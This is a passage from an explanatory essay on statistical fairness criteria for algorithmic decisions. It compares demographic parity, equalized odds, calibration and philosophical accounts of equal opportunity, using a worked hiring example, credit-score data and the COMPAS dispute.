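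The employer with room for all 850 high scorers selects 50% of A and 35% of B. It can close the gap by rejecting 150 high scorers from A, hiring 150 low scorers from B, or doing some of each. Rejecting a high scorer from A lowers the chance that the decision is right from 80% to 20%. Hiring a low scorer from B lowers it more, from 92% to 8%. The most accurate way to reach parity is therefore to reject 150 high scorers from A, about 120 of them qualified, and hire nobody extra from B.

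Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two popular free toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, using example code from the toolkits' guides. They ran Fairlearn on American census data and enforced equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the software raised the rate of the worse-off group and lowered that of the better-off group. AI Fairness 360 did the same on German credit data. These results alone do not prove levelling down in Parfit's sense, because one group did gain. Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found clearer cases in computer vision, where most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate in every group. Engineers can easily miss such losses, because fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

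Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead of requiring equal rates. Making the better-off group worse off then does not help the software meet the requirement. On the census data, they raised women's selection rate to the level of men's without changing the men's rate. The resulting accuracy was lower than under ordinary parity.

Whether that loss is justified depends on how much harm a mistaken selection does. In cancer screening, it leads to an unnecessary scan, while a missed case can lead to a death, so it is hard to justify lowering one group's detection rate just to match another's. To meet a minimum rate of 50%, the employer with 850 places would have to find another 150 jobs and give them to low scorers from B, about 138 of whom could not do the work. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking something from an advantaged group can be justified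 when a good is scarce, as it is when the employer has only 600 jobs to fill. Their objection to parity is therefore much stronger in medicine than in hiring.

### Equal averages and unequal people

Most egalitarian theories are about individuals, although computer scientists often describe parity, which compares groups, as an egalitarian rule. Parity can also hide opposite biases within a group. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group's members on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the two effects cancel out in the selection rate. If an employer is too generous to women with degrees and too harsh on women without them, the average for women may look fair even though the employer treats women without degrees unfairly.

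Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, suggest a better way to connect theories of justice with group fairness criteria. A theory of justice first specifies an ideal distribution among individuals. No real system achieves it, so some people get more than they should and others less. Group criteria then test whether these departures fall more heavily on one group.

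In the hiring example, suppose the ideal is an equal share for everyone, or 0.3 of a job each. Since jobs are indivisible, everyone who gets one is 0.7 above the ideal and everyone else is 0.3 below it. Under the original policy, members of A average 0.2 above the ideal and members of B average 0.2 below it. Under parity, both groups average the ideal. Parity stops the inequality from favouring one group, but it does not make the distribution among individuals any more equal, since 600 people still have a job and 1,400 do not.

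On this view, parity follows from egalitarianism only if the ideal is an equal share for every applicant. Few people hold that ideal for jobs. If the ideal is instead that qualified people get the jobs, the people who receive less than they should are the qualified applicants the employer rejects. A fair test then has to compare how often the employer rejects qualified applicants in each group.

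## Equal opportunity as a rule for algorithms

Hardt and colleagues proposed such a test in 2016 and named it "equality of opportunity". It requires *equal true positive rates*:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

A bank that meets this criterion gives people who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one, whatever their race. The criterion does not restrict how the bank treats people who would default. A stricter criterion, *equalized odds*, also requires equal false positive rates, so that people who would default have the same chance of a loan in every group.

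Both criteria require demographic parity among people with the same label. Selection rates may differ between groups, but only because the groups contain different shares of qualified people. A perfectly accurate predictor therefore always satisfies both criteria, but it can violate demographic parity.

In the hiring example, the employer can meet both criteria by drawing its 600 hires at random from all 850 high scorers.

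| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 353 | 247 |
| Qualified people hired | 282 | 141 |
| Selection rate | 35% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 56% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 14% |
| Precision | 80% | 57% |

Under equal opportunity, the employer hires about 424 qualified people, compared with 457 under its original policy and 411 under demographic parity. With this test, no other way of equalising the true positive rates does better. A qualified applicant from B now has the same chance of being hired as a qualified applicant from A, which answers her complaint about the original policy. Group A still gets 43% more jobs than group B, because it has twice as many qualified people.

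### Adjusting a finished score

A simple lottery works here because the test makes the same errors in both groups. Many scores make different errors in each group, so Hardt and colleagues describe a way to correct a score after training by changing only the rule that turns scores into decisions. To set that rule, the engineer needs to know how scores and labels are distributed in each group, but not which features the model used.

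A group's ROC curve shows its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the group up and to the right along the curve, because the algorithm accepts more qualified and more unqualified people.

To equalise true positive rates, the engineer picks one height on the graph and finds the threshold where each group's curve reaches it. A computer can try different heights until it finds the most profitable. Equalized odds is harder because both groups have to be at the same point, and their curves may not meet anywhere useful. The engineer can solve this by giving a group two thresholds, accepting everybody above the upper one, rejecting everybody below the lower one, and choosing at random among those in between. This can move the group to a point below its own curve that lies on the curve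 of another group, for which the score is less accurate.

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible prediction from the features and group membership, adjusting it without retraining the model produces the best possible decisions that satisfy either criterion.

Suppose the employer's test is worse at identifying B's qualified applicants, so that only 60% of them score high instead of 80%, and everything else stays the same. The table shows how many qualified people the employer can hire under each rule.

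| Rule | Test equally accurate | Test less accurate for B |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 457 | 450 |
| Equal true positive rates | 424 | 400 |
| Equalized odds | 424 | 386 |

Without a fairness rule, the employer loses only 7 qualified hires by using the bad test, so it has little reason to pay for a better one. With equal true positive rates it loses 24, and with equalized odds 38. Hardt and colleagues count this as a major advantage, because the organisation that chose the test now bears the losses from its faults and can also fix them. That argument is good for a bank that can expand its lending, but weaker when places are fixed, because some of the losses fall on other applicants. With the worse test, equal true positive rates require the employer to move 20 more jobs from A to B.

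To meet equalized odds in this example, the employer has to turn away 186 of A's 500 high scorers while giving 29 jobs by lot to A's low scorers. The employer is deliberately making its decisions about A as inaccurate as its decisions about B. The extra mistakes in A do not in themselves benefit anyone in B, so this is a case of levelling down. That is a good reason to prefer equal true positive rates when the better predictions for A do no harm.

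### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. The data covered Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

The study's imaginary lender profits from borrowers whose chance of not defaulting is above 82%, which corresponds to a common cut-off score of 620. Lending to someone who defaults costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would not have defaulted. Hardt and colleagues calculated the lender's profit under five rules.

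| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable one for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | One per group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group | 69.8% |

Under the two most profitable rules, Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Requiring equal true positive rates removed the gap by design and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal true positive rates because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy.

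The exact percentages are not reliable forecasts for a real bank. At a score of 620, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but only about 2% would have defaulted on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the higher figure because it makes the difference between their two criteria easier to see.

To calculate a true positive rate, you have to know how many of the rejected people were qualified. The study had credit records, which give some idea of this because they show whether people paid their other lenders. Most selectors lack such evidence. An employer, for example, rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so it has to estimate the rate from the people it hired, who are unlikely to be typical.

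### Two lenders with identical statistics

Both criteria use only the label, the group and the score or decision. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria *oblivious* and use two imaginary cases to show what these criteria can miss. Both cases can be told as stories about lenders.

The first lender knows each applicant's financial record and the language they speak at home. Language does not affect repayment, but it reveals which group a person belongs to, and the groups repay at different rates. The most accurate score uses both the record and the language, which looks like profiling. A score based on the record alone seems fairer and satisfies equalized odds.

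The second lender knows only how wealthy people are. Repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is therefore wealth itself, which does not look like discrimination but violates equalized odds. To comply, the lender has to lower everyone's score in the richer group and raise everyone's in the poorer one. Two people from different groups with the same wealth, and therefore the same chance of repaying, then get different scores.

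With suitable numbers, the two lenders' most accurate scores have exactly the same statistical relationship to group and repayment, and so do their corrected scores. A check based only on scores, group and repayment therefore cannot flag the first lender's profiling without also flagging the second lender's use of wealth.

A person who believes in equality of opportunity might well object to only one of them, because the principle concerns the grounds of a decision, and race and wealth are different grounds. Hardt and colleagues accept this limitation and say that neither meeting nor violating their criterion proves whether a system is fair. They recommend using it to identify problems for further investigation, which is a more modest use than its name suggests.

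### The assumption that people answer for their label

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, identified the assumptions under which equalized odds counts as equality of opportunity. They started from models like Roemer's, which separate circumstances from effort. "Effort" covers everything for which people are held accountable, including talent if society decides to hold them accountable for it.

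In their version, each person has an *actual benefit* a and a *deserved benefit* d, which depends on effort. The algorithm gives the person an advantage of u = a − d. Opportunity is equal if people with the same d have the same chances of each value of u, whatever their circumstances. Equalized odds follows from three substitutions:

- The person's group is their circumstance.
- The deserved benefit is the label, so d = 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one.
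- The actual benefit is the decision, so a = 1 for a person who gets the job and 0 for one who does not.

A qualified person then has an advantage of 0 if hired and −1 if rejected. If qualified people in both groups are equally likely to have an advantage of −1, the true positive rates are equal. An unqualified person has an advantage of +1 if hired and 0 if rejected, so the false positive rates are equal if unqualified people in both groups are equally likely to have an advantage of +1.

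Other substitutions give different criteria. If everybody deserves the same benefit, the result is demographic parity. If people deserve whatever the algorithm predicts for them, and the benefit is the label, the result is *predictive parity* (equal precision across groups) and equal accuracy across groups among the people who were not selected. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the second case with an online course that tells students whether they are likely to pass a hard oral exam. Students who fail have to wait a year, so the benefit is passing, and the prediction reflects how they studied.

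Heidari and colleagues call the version that yields equalized odds "Rawlsian" because it compares effort directly. A man and a woman who each have five years of education count as equals. Roemer would rank people within their own sex, so the most educated woman, with five years, might be the equal of the most educated man, with seven. Heidari and colleagues say that predictive parity follows from Roemer's ranking, but their proof assumes that everyone with the same prediction has the same rank. If an algorithm selects 35% of one group and 25% of another, a person 30% of the way down their group's ranking is selected in the first group and rejected in the second. These two people have the same rank but different predictions, so predictive parity follows from Roemer's ranking only when selection rates are equal.

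The derivation of equalized odds is sound, and it shows that the criterion rests on a strong moral assumption, that people with the same label are equally deserving, however they came to have it. In the hiring example, suppose that group B would have had 500 qualified members, as A does, if its schools had been as good. Then 250 people in B are unqualified because of bad schools, and equalized odds treats them the same as people who had every advantage and wasted it. Heidari and colleagues warn that a label at best records the current state of affairs, which past injustice may have shaped.

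Many people do not seem to share the assumption. For *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) asked online workers 55 questions each about pairs of imaginary criminal defendants. The workers chose which defendant deserved more lenient treatment and which benefited more from the algorithm's decision. Their answers depended on age, sex, race and criminal history as well as on whether the defendant had reoffended. The survey was small, and popular opinion does not settle what anyone deserves, as Yaghini and colleagues stress. But these answers are a problem for anyone who defends equalized odds as the obvious meaning of fairness.

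### An experiment on welfare

Heidari and colleagues also tried to show that a fairness criterion can cause harm when its moral assumption is false. They trained models on data from 1,994 American communities to predict each one's violent crime rate, and rescaled the results so that higher numbers meant less crime. They reasoned that predictions could affect policing, house prices and investment.

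They compared an existing technique with their own. The existing technique makes the sizes of over- and underestimates similar for majority-white and other communities, much as equalized odds does for yes-or-no decisions. Their method, inspired by Roemer, maximises the average welfare of the worse-off group while keeping prediction error below a limit. The existing technique soon closed the gaps in errors but left the worse-off group with very low welfare. Their method raised that group's welfare and let the gaps grow.

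This result is weak evidence about real neighbourhoods. Heidari and colleagues invented the welfare formulas and said so, and their method was bound to do well on the quantity that it maximised. The formulas are also strange. With y for the true label and ŷ for the predicted one, both between 0 and 1, welfare is

1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ in majority-white communities, and

1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y in the others.

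The first can never exceed 1. For a community with y = 0.5, the second exceeds 1 unless the prediction is below about 0.14. Heidari and colleagues report the welfare of whichever group does worse on average, so the group that suffered in their experiment may well have been the majority-white one. The experiment does show that equal errors can coexist with low welfare. This is unsurprising, because error rates do not measure how much an error matters to the people it affects.

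### Whether the criterion deserves its name

Williams's warrior society, in which only the rich are well enough fed to become strong, would satisfy a requirement of equal true positive rates. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 rich candidates and 10 of 1,000 poor ones are strong, and that the army takes all 510. The true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both classes. The army passes both of Hardt and colleagues' tests, although 98% of the warriors are rich.

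The criterion equalises results among people who are already qualified. It ignores how they became qualified, which was the subject of Williams's argument. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) therefore classifies it as a rule for fair contests, not for fair life chances. The criterion solves neither what the paper calls the "before" problem, which the warrior society illustrates, nor the "after" problem that Chambers described, in which the winners of one contest have an advantage in the next.

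A defender can reply that no rule for a single decision could be expected to repair a whole society, and that a fair contest is still worth having. Such a contest, known as careers open to talents, is a recognised version of equality of opportunity. But the rule does not fully match even this version. In the hiring example, picking the candidates most likely to do the job well results in the original policy, at least if the employer may treat group membership as evidence, and that policy has true positive rates of 80% and 23%.

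Khan and colleagues suggest a closer match, a view that the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus". It requires selectors to correct a test that underestimates some group, for example by giving bonus points to students who could not afford coaching. Hardt and colleagues' method captures this idea only in some cases, although Khan and colleagues think the match is exact. Fishkin's bonus points are meant to make predictions *more* accurate, and they help people who will do better than their scores suggest. High scorers from group B are less likely to be qualified than high scorers from A. A correction for accuracy would therefore take points away from the high scorers in B, but the requirement of equal true positive rates forbids this.

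The criterion is best understood as a narrower principle than equality of opportunity, that qualified people should not face a higher risk from a selector's mistakes because of their group. This demand is reasonable, and it can be justified without deciding whether people acquired their qualifications fairly. Because it leaves that question open, it cannot replace the broader ideal.

### Why Rawls's principle points towards parity

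As *RAWLSNET* (2021) emphasises, Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity compares people by innate talent and ambition, not by their qualifications at the time of hire. That difference leads to another formula. For each social class,

P(selected | class) = Σ P(selected | talent, class) × P(talent | class),

where the sum runs over every level of talent and ambition. Rawls requires the first factor to be the same for every class. If talent and ambition are spread equally across classes, the second factor is the same too. Every class then has the same selection rate, which is demographic parity.

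Buijsman similarly argues that the philosophical principle of equal opportunity matches demographic parity, or a conditional version of it, better than it matches the statistical criterion called equal opportunity. The most direct test of Rawls's principle would be to determine whether an applicant would have succeeded if they had been born into another class. But that requires a reliable causal model of how class affects schooling, ability and selection, and such models hardly ever exist. Parity is a practical substitute because it requires only a record of who applied, which group they came from and who succeeded.

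The requirements of conditional parity depend on the permitted factor. If that factor is the label, the result is equalized odds. A Rawlsian would have to condition on native talent and ambition, which nobody has measured. If the employer assumes that these are equal in groups A and B, the rule becomes ordinary parity, and each group gets 300 jobs.

Under this formula, Rawls's principle implies parity, but an employer can achieve parity and still violate the principle. For example, it could give poor applicants their full share of jobs, but give all of those jobs to the few who had won scholarships to expensive schools.

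It is also doubtful that Rawls's principle requires an individual employer to impose parity. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) notes that the principle requires massive redistribution to offset the unequal starts that families give their children. A society that had done this would probably have parity without imposing it on employers. Forcing parity on an employer in a society that has not done it produces the same result without changing the schools. Buijsman answers that companies are part of society and cannot leave justice entirely to governments, but agrees that other remedies may be better. Buijsman also limits the argument to jobs, education and other positions that give access to further advantages. For other goods, such as some loans, Buijsman would apply another of Rawls's principles and choose whatever leaves the worst-off as well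 off as possible.

### Procedures for fair life chances

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), an earlier version of Khan and colleagues' paper, argued that most fairness criteria are inspired by political philosophy but poorly grounded in it. The later paper offers two procedures intended to be better grounded, and illustrates them with a university that admits students on a single test score. The example assumes that one group scores much lower entirely because of circumstances.

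The luck-egalitarian procedure corrects for applicants' past circumstances. The university ranks each applicant among people with the same circumstances, as Roemer would, and selects on those ranks. Alice, who is from the disadvantaged group, is at the same percentile of her group as Bob is of his, so they count as having made the same effort and get the same decision, although Bob's score is higher.

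The Rawlsian procedure makes the same correction and adds support after admission. Alice will probably have to work much harder than Bob to do well on the course, because she arrives with less preparation. The university therefore admits both and gives Alice tutoring or a scholarship, so that the two have similar prospects in the next contest. Khan and colleagues recommend this procedure for decisions that shape people's later development, even if it leaves the institution worse off now.

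The luck-egalitarian procedure requires the university to know each applicant's circumstances and to have enough other people with the same circumstances for a ranking to be meaningful. The more circumstances it records, the fewer people share them. If it records only race, a rich Black applicant gets the same adjustment as a poor one. If it also records income, school, parents' education and health, each category may contain only a handful of people, and a rank among five applicants means very little. The Rawlsian procedure requires all of this information, plus evidence about how students with different preparation fare after admission and how much tutoring helps them. A university could collect such evidence over several years, but an employer using a hiring program that it bought could rarely do so.

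In the hiring example, ranking people within their groups has the same result as parity, including about 129 unqualified hires from B. Under the luck-egalitarian procedure, these hires must manage on their own, while under the Rawlsian one they receive training. Training is better if they can learn the missing skills quickly, though in that case "unqualified" was too harsh a description. Training doesn't solve the problem in jobs such as surgery, where people need years of preparation and mistakes harm others.

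The Rawlsian procedure is the more convincing of the two because it tries to remedy the disadvantage instead of only discounting it. But most of that remedy has to come from outside the algorithm, since a selection formula can admit Alice but someone still has to pay for her tutor.

### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, take another route. They do not say what makes people deserving. They propose a general condition with three blanks to fill in:

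- J, the *justifier*, is whatever justifies unequal outcomes, such as need, effort or merit.
- G is a socially important group, such as a race or sex.
- U is the benefit or harm that a person receives.

A decision rule offers *fair equality of chances* if, for every value j of the justifier and any two groups g and g′,

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j).

Under this rule, equally deserving people can expect the same benefit on average, whatever their group, though individuals may still be unlucky. Convicting an innocent person is always unjust, but Loi and colleagues think it is also *unfair* if a court convicts 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. They would not call the procedure unfair merely because its mistakes happened to fall more often on people born on odd dates, since birth dates do not divide society into groups that matter.

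The condition is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A lottery always satisfies it but often gives goods to people who do not deserve them.

Familiar criteria are special cases of the condition. In one example, a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. If being such a child is the only thing that justifies help, J is the label, U is the cash, and the condition becomes equalized odds. If Black children are more likely to leave school early, White children who receive cash will be less likely to have needed it than Black children who receive it, for the same reason that high scorers from group B are less often qualified. Loi and colleagues find this counterintuitive but accept it, because every rival criterion has some counterintuitive result.

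Justifying predictive parity takes a stranger example, in which a company lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars and, after ten hours of practice, advises each of them whether racing is safe enough. Suppose that people advised to race have a claim to survive and that people warned off do not have an equal claim. The advice is then the justifier and survival is the benefit, so the drivers advised to race should have the same survival rate in every group. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral theory to produce the result. The contrast suggests that equalized odds is easier to defend as a form of equal chances, since need or merit justifies a benefit more naturally than a prediction does.

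Unlike equal true positive rates, the condition can take into account inequalities from as far back as its user chooses. The warrior society satisfies it if strength justifies becoming a warrior, but not if native talent does, because talented poor children have almost no chance of becoming warriors. Loi and colleagues have not settled which justifier is right, and they say that their principle must always take its account of just outcomes from elsewhere. The principle is useful because it requires designers to write down the justifier, whereas under Hardt and colleagues' criterion the label can fill that role without anyone noticing.

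More ambitious versions of the rule require more data. An auditor needs to know the group, the benefit and the justifier for everyone, including people who were turned down. If the justifier is the label, the auditor can check the rule only once outcomes are known, and the decision may have changed those outcomes. To find out whether its cash kept children in school, the city would have to compare similar children who did and did not get it, perhaps by drawing lots among borderline cases. If the justifier is native talent, waiting will not help, because nobody records what people could have become with better schools.

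## Why the two rules conflict and what decides between them

An employer can rarely equalise both selection rates and error rates, for a simple arithmetical reason. Everyone who gets a job is either qualified or unqualified, so in any group

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

Under equalized odds, both rates are the same in the two groups. Subtracting group B's selection rate from group A's therefore leaves

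gap in selection rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates.

Demographic parity requires the gap between the two groups' selection rates to be zero. Under equalized odds, that happens only if the groups have equal base rates or if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case the score is useless, because qualified people are no more likely to get a job than unqualified ones. With the employer's real test, equalized odds gives jobs to 35% of group A and 25% of group B.

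A more accurate test makes the conflict worse. Under equalized odds, a worthless test would give each group 300 of the 600 jobs, the existing test gives them 353 and 247, and a perfect test would give them 400 and 200. A perfect test would raise qualified people's chance of a job from 56% to 80% in both groups, but it would also widen the gap between the groups' hiring rates. That gap can never exceed the gap in base rates, because it equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which is at most 1.

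### Combining parity with equal true positive rates

Equal true positive rates are easier to combine with parity, because false positive rates can then differ. The employer can take 300 high scorers from A and, from B, 196 high scorers and 104 low scorers. The table compares this with the earlier results, with A's figure first in each pair.

| Rule | Jobs | True positive rates | False positive rates | Precision | Qualified people hired |
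|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 500, 100 | 80%, 23% | 20%, 6% | 80%, 57% | 457 |
| Equalized odds | 353, 247 | 56%, 56% | 14%, 14% | 80%, 57% | 424 |
| Parity | 300, 300 | 48%, 69% | 12%, 17% | 80%, 57% | 411 |
| Parity with equal true positive rates | 300, 300 | 48%, 48% | 12%, 24% | 80%, 40% | 360 |

The employer makes 12 (3%) fewer qualified hires under parity than under equalized odds. Requiring equal true positive rates as well as parity reduces qualified hires by another 51. All 300 hires from A are already high scorers, so the employer cannot raise A's true positive rate above 48% and has to lower B's instead, by rejecting 154 of B's high scorers while hiring 104 of its low scorers. Nobody in A gains anything and B gets no more jobs than before, so it is hard to see why anyone on either side of the argument should want this.

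### COMPAS and equal precision

The best-known dispute about fair algorithms, over a program called COMPAS, also involved precision, the share of selected people who have the predicted trait. COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants, based on records from Broward County, Florida. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

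| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| Marked as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica correctly objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied, also correctly, that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races.

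Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could hardly fail to be true together. In any group,

false positive rate = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × true positive rate.

The middle term is the number of mistaken higher-risk scores for each correct one. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, unless the predictions are perfect or correctly identify nobody.

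If COMPAS's precision and true positive rate for Black defendants had equaled those for white defendants, its false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. To lower the 38% to 23% at the same precision, COMPAS would have had to flag only 32% of Black reoffenders, instead of the 72% it actually flagged. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to give up equal precision, because allowing even a small difference in precision makes a wide range of error rates possible.

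Differences in criminal records explained only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants' odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times those of white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, their odds were still 1.7 times as high.

The data have faults, but they do not remove the conflict. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data set contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Precision is therefore lower than the table shows, though the error rates hardly change. The label's reliance on arrests is a more serious problem, because American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the year that Chouldechova cites.

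Equal precision would be a strange rule for the employer with 600 jobs. Even if the employer hired only high scorers from B, just 57% of them would be qualified, so it would have to hire enough low scorers from A to bring the qualified share of its hires from A down to the same level. It would end up with at most 343 qualified people, fewer than under any rule in the hiring table.

### The same conflict for scores

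Changing the cut-off cannot remove the conflict, because it also affects the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 70%, 70% have the predicted trait.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the trait get the same average score in each group.
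- *Balance for the negative class*: people who lack the trait get the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. A short version of the proof starts from a group with base rate p. Calibration makes the average score in the group equal to p. If x is the average score of people with the trait and y that of people without it, then

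p = px + (1 − p)y, or y = (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − x).

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But if p differs between the groups, so does p / (1 − p). The equation can then hold for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, which are the scores of a perfect predictor.

The employer's estimates illustrate the theorem. They are calibrated, at 80% for high scorers and 20% for low scorers from A, and 57% and 8% for those from B. Yet the average estimate for qualified people is 68% in A and 47% in B.

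Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the program with a human judge does not avoid it. They did not recommend any condition over the others.

### Hedden's argument that most criteria are not requirements

Many writers concluded that every imperfect algorithm must be unfair to somebody. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that most of the criteria were never requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines that each person receives a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

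In the first room, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In the second, ten people have 60% coins and ten have 40% coins. If the coins land in proportion to their chances, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the results are not:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
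| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Yet it treats nobody unfairly because of their room, since it uses the best possible evidence and ignores the rooms. It makes more mistakes in the second room only because the coins there are closer to 50-50. Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. Of the eleven he examines, calibration is the only one his argument does not rule out.

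Hedden still accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision. When it does, the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm. For example, a city worried that a congestion charge hurts poor drivers could keep the charge and cut those drivers' income tax.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that one can learn a coin's chances by tossing it, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from other people's records. They think this may violate a person's right to be treated as an individual, so predictions about people have to meet extra conditions. However, Hedden also describes a version in which real defendants with calibrated risk scores are assigned to the two rooms at random. Those scores can be based on other people's records, and the error rates can still differ between the rooms without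 being unfair to anyone in them.

A better reply starts from Hedden's admission that rooms have no effect on anybody's life, whereas race affects where people live, how they are schooled and how closely the police watch them. Equal error rates might therefore be required for groups like races even though they are not required for random rooms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. This condition fits both cases well, because nobody can improve on the coins' labels, but an employer whose test is bad at identifying qualified people from B can often buy a better one.

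Calibration may not deserve its special status either. Its defenders say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race, but 61.2% of the men it rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. Calibration by race therefore does not establish what a high score means for a Black woman. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because the people about whom a predictor is wrong can themselves be defined as a group.

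Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that a lack of calibration is unfair in some settings but not in others. Even if miscalibration were always unfair, requiring calibration would not determine how many jobs group B should get, because the employer can use the same calibrated estimates to give B 100, 247 or 300 jobs.

### Where the difference in base rates comes from

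The two rules conflict only because the recorded base rates differ, so the choice between them depends largely on why the rates differ. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues distinguished the traits that matter for a decision, such as ability, from the measurements a selector sees, such as test scores. Nobody observes the traits directly, so anyone who calls a procedure fair has to assume something about how the measurements relate to them. Friedler and colleagues described two such assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are roughly accurate and the measured differences are real. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the underlying trait, so any measured difference comes from biased measurement.

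If the employer's records are accurate, B has 250 qualified applicants, and parity means passing over qualified people from A for unqualified people from B. If the groups are really equal, B has 500 qualified applicants, and the managers who rated past employees failed to recognise half of them. The conflict then disappears, because any rule that gives truly qualified people the same chance in both groups, and does the same for truly unqualified people, will give each group 300 jobs. An auditor who relies on the managers' ratings will still find that parity violates equalized odds, but only because those ratings are wrong.

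Employers can sometimes find out which assumption is closer to the truth by tracking how the people they hire perform, as Benson and colleagues did with the retail chain's staff. If B's hires do better than their scores predicted, the measurement is probably biased. If they do no better, the measured gap is more likely to be real. This method fails if the later assessments have the same bias as the earlier ones.

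In a third case, which Hertweck and colleagues call unjust life's bias, the gap is real but an injustice, such as worse schools, caused it. Better measurement cannot resolve this case, because the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of the injustice. If the employer replaces equalized odds with parity, Group A loses 53 jobs, 42 of them held by qualified people who did nothing to cause the injustice. Group B gains 53, of which 30 go to qualified people and 23 to unqualified ones.

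That drawback might be acceptable for an office job that leads to better jobs later, but not for surgery. The case for parity is also weaker if the employer could reduce the gap itself at a reasonable cost, for example by training people before selecting them.

Khan and colleagues interpret the impossibility theorems morally. They distinguish a backward-looking contest, which rewards the qualifications people already have, from a forward-looking contest, which tries to estimate fairly how well people will do. They associate calibration and predictive parity with the backward-looking contest, and equal error rates with the forward-looking one. On their reading, no contest can be fair in both ways when people have had unfair life chances, because those chances affect both past achievements and future performance.

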